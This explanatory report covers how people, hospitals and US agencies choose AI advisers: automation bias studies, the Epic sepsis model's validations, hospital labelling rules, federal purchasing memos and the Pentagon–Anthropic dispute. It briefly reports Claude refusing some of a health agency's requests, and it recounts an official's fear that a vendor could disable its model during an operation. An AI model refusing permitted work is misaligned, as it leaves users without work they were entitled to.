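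Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026) gives the results.

| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading information. Many participants therefore never got the good advice the model could have given, and failed before automation bias could matter. The gap between the models alone and the people using them is much smaller for the course of action, which probably matters more to a patient. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right action only a little over half the time.

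A model's score on medical cases therefore poorly predicts how well people will do with it. In this trial, participants identified conditions little more than a third as often as the models did alone. If that ratio held for every model, a five-point lead on the test would shrink to less than two points when the public used the models. But the ratio probably varies, since some models may be better at asking for missing details or explaining which possibility is most urgent. A model with a lower test score could then be the better adviser. Newer models may draw out more information than the three in the trial, which are now old, but only a test with real users can show whether they do.

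A doctor who knows which symptoms matter can describe a case more completely, so a model's test score may be a better guide for doctors than for patients. But the score doesn't measure how doctors will react when the model is wrong.

### Errors that nobody notices

People who accept a wrong answer usually count it as a good one, so the adviser seems more accurate to them than it is. This affects which adviser they choose. Suppose someone asks 100 questions of an adviser that is right 80% of the time, and checks a random quarter of the answers against a reliable source. They will catch about 5 of the 20 wrong answers. If they count the other 15 as good, the adviser will seem to be right about 95% of the time.

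| | Checked | Accepted unchecked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Errors the person notices | 5 | 0 | 5 |

This person has noticed five errors in 100 answers and may well think the adviser is right 95% of the time. But they checked only 25 of those answers, and 20 were right, so the true figure is 80%.

People are more likely to check answers that look doubtful, which favours advisers whose errors are convincing. If an adviser gets 30 of 100 answers wrong, but the errors look so plausible that the person checks only one in ten of them, the person will notice three. The adviser will seem to be right 97% of the time, and the person will prefer it to a more accurate adviser that seems to be right less often.

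The same thing happens when people judge answers against their own opinion. If *a* is the adviser's real accuracy, the share of its answers that seem right is

a × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong answers accepted)

Someone who accepts 95% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones will think that an adviser with 85% accuracy is right about 91% of the time, and that one with 70% accuracy is right 87.5% of the time, so a 15-point difference looks like less than four. By the formula for track records, this person would need about 120 answers from each adviser to tell them apart if they knew which answers were correct. With only their own impressions, they would need more than 1,000, and someone who accepts every answer could never tell the two apart.

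People who judge an adviser by their own final answers overrate it only if they accept its wrong answers more often than they reject its right ones. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors ended with a wrong answer on 67 questions where the advice was right. Where the advice was wrong, they gave up a right answer on 17 questions, and on 44 more they were wrong from the start and may have agreed with it. Judging by their final answers, they would have thought the system was right between 81% and 87% of the time, below its true 87.5%.

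The people most likely to overrate an adviser may also be those who need it most. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that the most deferential users in Xu and colleagues' study did worst without AI. Among participants without medical training, the deferential ones were right 65.8% of the time unaided, compared with 72.5% for the others. Some of this difference comes from the definition of "deferential", which required a participant to get every image wrong that the AI got wrong. People who are good at the task will do that less often, however much they trust the AI.

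### Ignoring correct advice

People lose right answers by ignoring good advice as well as by following bad advice. They may lose more by ignoring good advice, though experiments with planted errors can give the opposite impression. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing about 41,000 human judgments on tasks including skin cancer, colonoscopy images, fake videos and the risk of rearrest. The AI systems were right 77% of the time on average.

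In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person's own answer was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in only 34% of these cases, so they missed about 14 right answers. In another 13 cases, the AI was wrong and the person was right. People gave up their own answer in 20% of those, losing fewer than three right answers. They therefore missed about five times as many right answers by ignoring correct advice as they lost by following wrong advice. In roughly ten more cases, both were wrong, so no disagreement prompted people to reconsider.

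Doctors using a language model can show the same reluctance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some American doctors access to GPT-4. Sánchez (2026) summarises the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*: doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the shortfall may have come from how doctors asked their questions, as in the Oxford trial, rather than from rejecting good answers. An organisation that bought a better model for these doctors might have seen little benefit.

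The best evidence from real care is more favourable to AI. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and reduced the work of reading the images by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI. Sánchez notes that most evidence of harm comes from smaller or non-randomised studies. In one of these, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before their clinics started using it routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. If AI caused that fall, relying on good AI advice could gradually weaken the skill doctors need to notice bad advice.

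### What helps

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is an easy remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. Xu and colleagues showed some participants the AI's suggestion first and had others answer first. With written explanations, showing the AI's suggestion first raised the share of doctors who deferred to it by 19 percentage points. Once everyone had answered twice, however, overall accuracy was about the same in either order. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether they consulted it as a first or a second opinion. Deciding first also helps people choose an adviser, because those who have written down their own answer will at least notice when the adviser disagrees.

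Warnings on doubtful answers have better support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light accuracy rating averaged from the ratings of three models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so it's unclear which of them helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that models share.

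*AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and adding visual explanations didn't remove the effect. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has suggested showing users the probability of each output and making them feel accountable for their decisions.

Berger and colleagues propose keeping the two judgments apart altogether. A person and an AI system each answer without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides, also without AI advice. This is a majority vote among two people and an AI system, in which the third vote is needed only to break a tie. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

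p × a + p × (1 − a) × p + (1 − p) × a × p

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the second person sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the second person sides with the AI. The table assumes that people are right 70% of the time and that those who take advice accept it at the rates Berger and colleagues observed.

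| Method | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One person takes the AI's advice | 77% | 73% |
| Independent answers, with a second person to break ties | 85% | 78% |

Independent answers do better than advice with either system. Choosing the better system adds about six points with independent answers but about four with advice, because people given advice ignore much of what the better system gets right.

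The gains were smaller in the ten datasets because real errors overlap. Independent answers beat AI advice in all of them, by 4.45 points when Berger and colleagues pooled the data. They calculated this from answers people had already given in other studies and did not test the method in a clinic. The method also did worse than advice when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right only 51% of the time without help, and some forms of AI advice with explanations did better than independent answers.

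The main drawback is that the method needed a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. A hospital could save its senior doctors for those cases. Someone at home could do something similar by writing down their own answer before asking a chatbot, then calling a pharmacist if the answers differ. They would need to describe the problem to the pharmacist without mentioning the chatbot's answer.

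## The Epic sepsis model: how hospitals choose

Doctors usually use the AI system their hospital has chosen. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis before independent researchers had properly tested it, even though hospitals employ experts and can test a system on their own patients' records. With those advantages, a hospital ought to choose better than someone picking a chatbot at home.

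Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that 1.7 million American adults are hospitalized with it each year, and cites studies linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A reliable early warning would therefore be valuable.

### A tool that came with the record system

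Epic Systems sells software that many American hospitals use to keep patient records. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses those records to calculate each patient's risk score for sepsis. The hospital picks a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it. The first version was a regression formula that multiplied facts about the patient by fixed weights, the same at every hospital, and turned the total into a score.

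Treatment guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, and a hospital with Epic's software already had a tool for it. Switching that tool on was much easier than connecting another company's product to the records, so Epic's sepsis model was in effect the default. Hospitals choose a record system for many reasons, such as billing and scheduling, so the model's popularity is weak evidence of how well it predicts sepsis.

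Epic reported the model's accuracy as an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. The AUC covers every possible alert threshold, so it measures how well the scores separate the two groups but not how many alerts a ward will get.

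### The Michigan test

In an external validation, someone other than a system's maker tests it on data from where it will be used. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes at the University of Michigan's hospital. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

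The AUC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of the stays. At the threshold the researchers used, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases.

Doctors had already acted on most of the sepsis cases the model caught. Of the 843 patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The model raised 38 alerts for every patient whose treatment it might have sped up. It probably flagged so many patients who were already being treated partly because its formula used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

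### Two thousand patients

Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83% in the Michigan study. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. If 7% of 2,000 patients have sepsis, these rates give the following numbers.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
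| Alert | 46 | 316 | 362 |
| No alert | 94 | 1,544 | 1,638 |
| Total | 140 | 1,860 | 2,000 |

Only 46 of the 362 alerts are for patients with sepsis, or about one in eight. A false alarm rate of 17% sounds tolerable, but it applies to the 1,860 patients without sepsis, who outnumber the others by 13 to one. The general formula for the share of alerts that are right is

sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

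where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. If only 2% of the patients had sepsis, the same model would catch 13 of 40 cases and raise 333 false alarms, or about 26 alerts for each true case. A hospital with fewer sepsis patients would find the alerts less useful even if the model separated its patients just as well.

A single accuracy percentage would hide all this. The model classifies 1,590 of these 2,000 patients correctly, or 79.5%. A tool that never raised an alert would be useless, yet it would classify about 93% of them correctly.

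### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, it objected that the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up and left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. Tuning matters because a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, though it would also have missed more cases. But the AUC takes every threshold into account, so changing the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

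A more important difference was how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A billing code shows that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay but not when it began, so it is a poor basis for judging whether a warning came in time.

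Epic's figure could therefore have been accurate but measured something that mattered less to doctors. A buyer who saw only the AUC could not have known this. A single independent test would not have shown how well the model would perform elsewhere, either. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across external validations.

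### The second version

Epic released version 2 in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on data from their own past patients. Epic also changed how the model defines sepsis, using a clinical definition instead of billing codes.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

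| Health system | AUC | Threshold at which it catches 60% | Share of flagged patients with sepsis | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Version 2 beat version 1 on every measure at every site. Version 1's AUC for the same patients ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figures for version 2, from three sites, were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the maker's claim held up well. The researchers cite a video call with two Epic employees as the source for those figures, which most buyers couldn't look up.

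The new model was also better at warning doctors of sepsis they didn't yet know about. When the researchers counted only warnings that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a body culture or a blood test for lactate, the AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

The thresholds are a good argument for local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The model did worst at the two purely specialist referral centres, where patients' illnesses tend to be more complex and sepsis more often begins after admission.

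The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before then (see the last column of the table). Counting them as missed, version 2 caught about 42% of all cases in Michigan and 54% at Emory, not 60%. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

The number of alerts staff must handle to find one case of sepsis depends on how alerts are counted. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes, so one patient can cross the threshold many times. If each patient is counted once, about one in every four to eight flagged patients has sepsis. If every high score is counted, it takes between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case that begins within 12 hours. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which reduces the total but doesn't make the remaining alerts more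 accurate.

The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates didn't change after the switch to version 2, which suggests the effect was small. This problem is hard to avoid once a model is in use. The researchers would have preferred to run both models without showing staff the alerts, but the hospitals relied on them for patient care. All four sites had trained the model on their own patients before using it, so the results may not apply to a hospital that skips this step. The study also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

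In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations were still using version 1. Epic had by then offered version 2, the better model, for nearly three years. Some organisations may have had good results from version 1, and version 2 takes work to set up.

### Which hospitals test their models

National surveys suggest that many hospitals don't check the models they use. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* reports that 65% of American hospitals used predictive models, according to a study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota. Of these, 79% had models from the company that supplied their record system. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* adds that 59% had models from other companies and 54% had built some themselves.

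Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested for bias, that is, whether a model works less well for some groups of patients. So about a quarter of all American hospitals (39% of the 65% with models) were using predictive models without having tested their accuracy locally. Hospitals were more likely to test models that predict risks to inpatients than models for billing or outpatient follow-up.

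Even the 61% is generous, because a hospital may have tested only one of its models. ASTP (2025), the federal health technology office, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Most evaluated models for accuracy and bias, but fewer did so for all or most of their models. Three-quarters said that more than one body was accountable for evaluation. This might mean that several committees review models thoroughly, or that each leaves the work to another.

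Money seems to affect whether hospitals test models locally. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals were more likely to do so if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. In a summary by the University of Minnesota, Nong warns of a "growing digital divide" in which poorer hospitals buy off-the-shelf models that may not suit their patients. Poorer hospitals are therefore the least able to adapt a model and the least likely to find out that it needs adapting.

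The number of patients is a separate obstacle. Suppose a hospital wants to measure a sepsis model's sensitivity to within ten percentage points either way, and the true figure is about 60%. The number of sepsis cases it needs is

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92

If 3.5% of patients develop sepsis, as at Emory, that takes about 2,600 patients. Emory's six hospitals saw 54,420 patients in two months, so they would have enough in three days. A rural hospital with 1,000 patients a year would need more than two and a half years. Extra money wouldn't shorten that wait, but small hospitals could pool their results with others that treat similar patients.

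### Tools built on language models

Language models are harder for a hospital to test than sepsis alerts. A hospital can work out a sepsis alert's error rates from its records, because each alert turns out to be right or wrong. A chatbot's answer about a drug, or its summary of a patient's history, has no outcome to compare it with, so someone with clinical training has to read a sample and mark it. Olsen (2026) reports in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information* that federal health officials said in June 2026 that the health sector had responded to their call for views on AI by asking for help with evaluating AI tools, among other requests.

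Some of these tools reach hospitals through their records software, as the sepsis model did. In 2023, Epic began offering a feature that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft replies to patients' messages. A hospital that accepts such a feature has again chosen a records supplier more than a model, and the supplier may later change the model.

Doctors also choose tools for themselves. OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from the medical literature, is free to American doctors who verify their credentials, and it earns money from advertising. In July 2025 the company said more than 40% of the country's doctors used it. A doctor can start using such a tool without a purchasing committee reviewing it, much as consumers take up ChatGPT because it is free and well known.

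Doctors accept some wrong advice without noticing, so a tool may seem more accurate to them than it is. A hospital could get a fairer estimate from a blind test on its doctors' real questions, but it would first have to ask the doctors which tools they already use.

### The federal labelling rule

For a short time, American hospitals have had a legal right to much of the information that buyers of the first sepsis model lacked. HTI-1, a federal rule published in January 2024, applied to federally certified record systems. Hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% of hospitals had it in 2021, according to the Federal Register.

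Under HTI-1, a certified system that supplied a predictive tool had to show its users 31 facts about the tool, called source attributes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives the deadline as 31 December 2024 and lists attributes including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the uses it isn't suitable for, and the data its developer trained and tested it on. The attributes also covered the tool's known risks, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People often call such a list a "model card". The rule also required developers to manage the risks of their tools.

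A label like this could have helped a careful buyer of the first sepsis model, because the validation details might have revealed the billing codes and prompted questions about timing. But a hurried buyer might have seen an AUC of up to 0.83 and looked no further. The rule made developers disclose their evidence, but a hospital still needed someone who could judge it. A chatbot that a doctor opens in a web browser isn't part of the record system, so the rule didn't cover it.

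The government has now decided to abolish the labels. In December 2025 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, proposed a rule called HTI-5. The law firm Reed Smith says ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. ONC issued the final rule on 26 October 2026. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that it removed 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, rather than the 34 proposed, but still ended the labels. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the rule also ends the duties to keep the labels up to date and to manage risks. GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives the effective date as 28 December 2026, so in early December the requirement is still in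 force.

According to Nonalgorithmic's blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), ONC's main evidence for removing the labels was that clinicians rarely opened them while caring for patients. ONC also argued that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. Most public comments on the labels opposed removing them. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were the hospital teams responsible for purchasing, governance and safety.

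That objection is strong, because clinicians on a ward aren't choosing a model. A committee that reads a label once and rejects a poor tool may protect thousands of patients, yet it would barely affect a count of how often people open labels. But the commenters explain who could use the labels, not how many committees did. Both national surveys describe hospitals before the deadline, so they can't show whether the labels led to more testing or better purchases. The requirement will have lasted two years, which is little time for a hospital to replace a model it already had.

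The expected saving of $1.55 billion covers the whole rule, not just the labels, so it doesn't settle the matter either. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make record systems, welcomed several of the changes but didn't mention the labels in its statement.

From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it. Nonalgorithmic recommends that purchase contracts require the 31 attributes, with new information at each model update, and points out that the FDA does not review many of the tools inside record systems. A large health system can probably insist on such contract terms. A small rural hospital loses the most when the labels are removed, because it has less bargaining power and too few patients to test a model quickly itself.

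## How the US government buys AI models

The US federal government has the bargaining power that small hospitals lack, and it has rules directing agencies to test AI systems before buying them. In August and September 2025, it arranged access to chatbots from four leading companies for a dollar or less per agency. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using one of these chatbots, Anthropic's Claude, after a dispute over what the military could use it for.

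### The testing rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, writes the rules for how federal agencies buy AI. In memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), OMB told agencies to test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one. Contracts must also let an agency check a system regularly after buying it, for example every quarter.

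For independent tests, an agency must use its own test data, withhold it from the vendor, and make it as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. This is local validation, which many hospitals skip. Withholding the data also prevents the vendor from tuning its model to the test.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude in 2025 instead of the government version, and Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Testing the model on typical disease-control questions would probably have revealed this in advance, whereas a general benchmark probably wouldn't have.

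The memo also addresses model changes made without notice, a problem ChatGPT's users had in April 2025. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one falls short. It also advises agencies to consider requiring notice of new features.

The rules leave a lot to each agency's judgment. They set no minimum accuracy or number of test questions, and an agency may let the vendor do the testing if the agency monitors it closely. Contracts must not stop an agency from sharing test results internally, but the memo doesn't direct agencies to publish them, so outsiders can't use the memo to find out how many agencies tested accuracy before buying, or which models did best.

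The memo doesn't cover intelligence agencies or AI bought as part of a national security system. It also exempts common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency can therefore acquire AI features through software it already has, much as hospitals got the sepsis model through their record systems.

### Four chatbots for less than $3

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other agencies, and under its OneGov programme it bargains for the whole government as a single customer. It announced the first of its OneGov AI agreements, with OpenAI, on 6 August 2025 (GSA, 2025), and one with Anthropic on 12 August (GSA, 2025). An agreement with Google followed later that month at a lower price than either (GSA, 2025). In September, GSA added Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, at a lower price and for a longer period than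 any of the first three (GSA, 2025).

| Company | Product | Price per agency | How long the price lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise | $1 | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude for Enterprise and Claude for Government | $1 | – |
| Google | Gemini for Government | $0.47 | "Through 2026" |
| xAI | Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast | $0.42 | 18 months, to March 2027 |

The reseller Carahsoft's *Transform Agency Operations with Google Gemini for Government through GSA OneGov* gives an earlier end date of 30 September 2026 for Google's price.

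Agencies used to pay far more. A GSA spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that ChatGPT Enterprise had cost $191 per user a year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000 a year (*GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*).

At these prices, an agency could try all four products and compare them for less than $3. In August 2025, GSA also opened USAi, a platform where agencies can try models from several companies. But a short trial of two similar models can easily favour the less accurate one.

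A proper test costs the same whatever the price of the product. Suppose a benefits office puts the same 500 old enquiries to two chatbots, and an official spends six minutes marking each of the 1,000 answers. That takes 100 hours, or $6,000 at $60 an hour. A manager who sets the testing effort by the size of the purchase could justify spending $6,000 before a $191,000 purchase, but will skip the test if the product costs $1.

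A chatbot's price is a bad guide to how much testing is worthwhile, because most of the loss from a weak chatbot comes from its mistakes. If 1,000 staff each ask two questions on 250 working days a year, a chatbot that is five percentage points less accurate gives them 25,000 more wrong answers. If each wrong answer wastes ten minutes, the agency loses more than 4,000 hours a year, about 40 times the hours the test would have taken.

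GSA credits the AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, which works out to about $400 in savings per employee. The real saving depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought. For example, an agency that gets 1,000 licences for a total of $1 instead of $191 each saves $190,999 only if it would otherwise have bought them all at the higher price.

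### When the cheap year ends

Laura Stanton of GSA said it made the first deals because agencies wanted to try new technologies before committing to a lengthy purchase. For the period after the trial, GSA has announced a second agreement with OpenAI that gives agencies half off the usual price for what they use. It is due to start on 1 October 2026 and run for 27 months. The xAI agreement already let agencies upgrade to subscriptions with more features and higher limits.

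By the end of a year at a low price, staff have learned how one product behaves, written instructions that suit it and perhaps built other software around it. Suppose an agency has 1,000 employees and each needs four hours to switch to another product. At $60 an hour, switching would cost $240,000. If the agency pays its current supplier $100,000 a year, a rival that charged 20% less would save it only $45,000 over 27 months. The agency would lose money by switching to an equally good rival, so the current supplier has little need to match the rival's price. Switching to a more accurate rival could still be worthwhile, but the agency would have to keep testing products to find out.

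M-25-22 is meant to make it easier for agencies to switch vendors. Contracts must include protections such as help with handing over knowledge, data in a form that other vendors can use, and rights to code written for the agency. These protections help more with moving data and code than with changing staff habits. In a footnote, Vought also suggests favouring vendors that charge everyone the same public price and don't use minimum spending or exclusive discounts to concentrate an agency's business. The second OpenAI agreement partly meets this standard because it has no access fee, minimum order or spending commitment. The $1 prices were public, but vendors didn't charge them to everyone. But four competitors made similar offers within two months, so an agency that wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor could have used several from the start.

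### Unbiased AI principles

In July 2025 Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The December memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) turned the order into conditions for nearly every language model that agencies buy. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to express uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

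Agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- a model, system or data card, which often summarises the training, the known risks and the model's benchmark scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency may ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, including the vendor's own tests for bias, the model's instructions for handling disputed questions, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. The memo discourages agencies from demanding sensitive technical data such as the trained parameters. Agencies that buy through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation.

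The memo doesn't set a passing score or require a particular test. Each agency has to decide from the vendor's documents whether a model complies. Under the memo, contracts should make the requirements a condition of payment, so that the agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts, which agencies have to change only where practicable.

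One vendor test the memo mentions uses pairs of politically opposed prompts. A tester might ask for the best case for stricter gun laws and then for looser ones, and compare the answers' length, tone and number of refusals. This can reveal one-sidedness, but a model can treat both sides alike and still get facts wrong, such as a tax limit. Users' reports are also incomplete, because people notice bias against their own views more readily than bias towards them, and they don't report errors they haven't spotted.

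The truth-seeking principle is more useful for finding an accurate adviser. An agency could test whether a model follows it by mixing questions that have no reliable answer with ordinary ones and counting how often the model guesses. The optional disclosures include benchmark scores for accuracy on ambiguous and straightforward questions, and a footnote allows agencies to use vendors' disclosures more broadly when comparing offers. An agency that wanted to choose a model for its accuracy could therefore use M-26-04 to get some of the evidence, though most of it would come from the vendor.

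OMB asked for developers' model cards on language models in the same month that federal health officials proposed abolishing similar labels in hospital record systems. OMB's memo, M-26-04, expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI won contracts worth up to the same amount, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s GSA seals major Google contract offering Gemini AI to agencies*. Anthropic had already passed an 18-month security review. Its terms for military customers allowed uses such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and couldn't directly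 see how the military used the model.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

#### Each side's case

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive gave a separate reason for each restriction. He based the one on surveillance on values and gaps in the law. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. His concern about weapons was mainly that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to select and attack targets without a human. He accepted that the department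 makes military decisions and may choose its contractors, and offered to help it move to another provider.

The department mainly argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", according to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy. But he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that the department said it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, accused him of wanting to control the military personally.

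Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memo in which Michael also expressed concern that Anthropic might disable its software, because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

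Sellers of credence goods usually have reason to hide their products' weaknesses, but here the seller told the buyer that its product wasn't good enough for a particular job. A buyer looking for an accurate adviser would want that information, whatever it thought of the seller's right to put it in a contract. But the department's concern was also reasonable, because an army that depends on a model during an operation needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw or weaken it. Most of the evidence on that is hard to test in advance.

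#### The ban

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude. The supply chain risk label is for companies that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was dangerous and the second implied it was essential.

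Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. The order covered civilian agencies that had accepted the $1 offer, regardless of how well Claude had worked for them. Hegseth made a formal designation on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

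Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had used two laws.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252, a narrower procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | For Anthropic on nearly all claims | For the department, by two judges to one |
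| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

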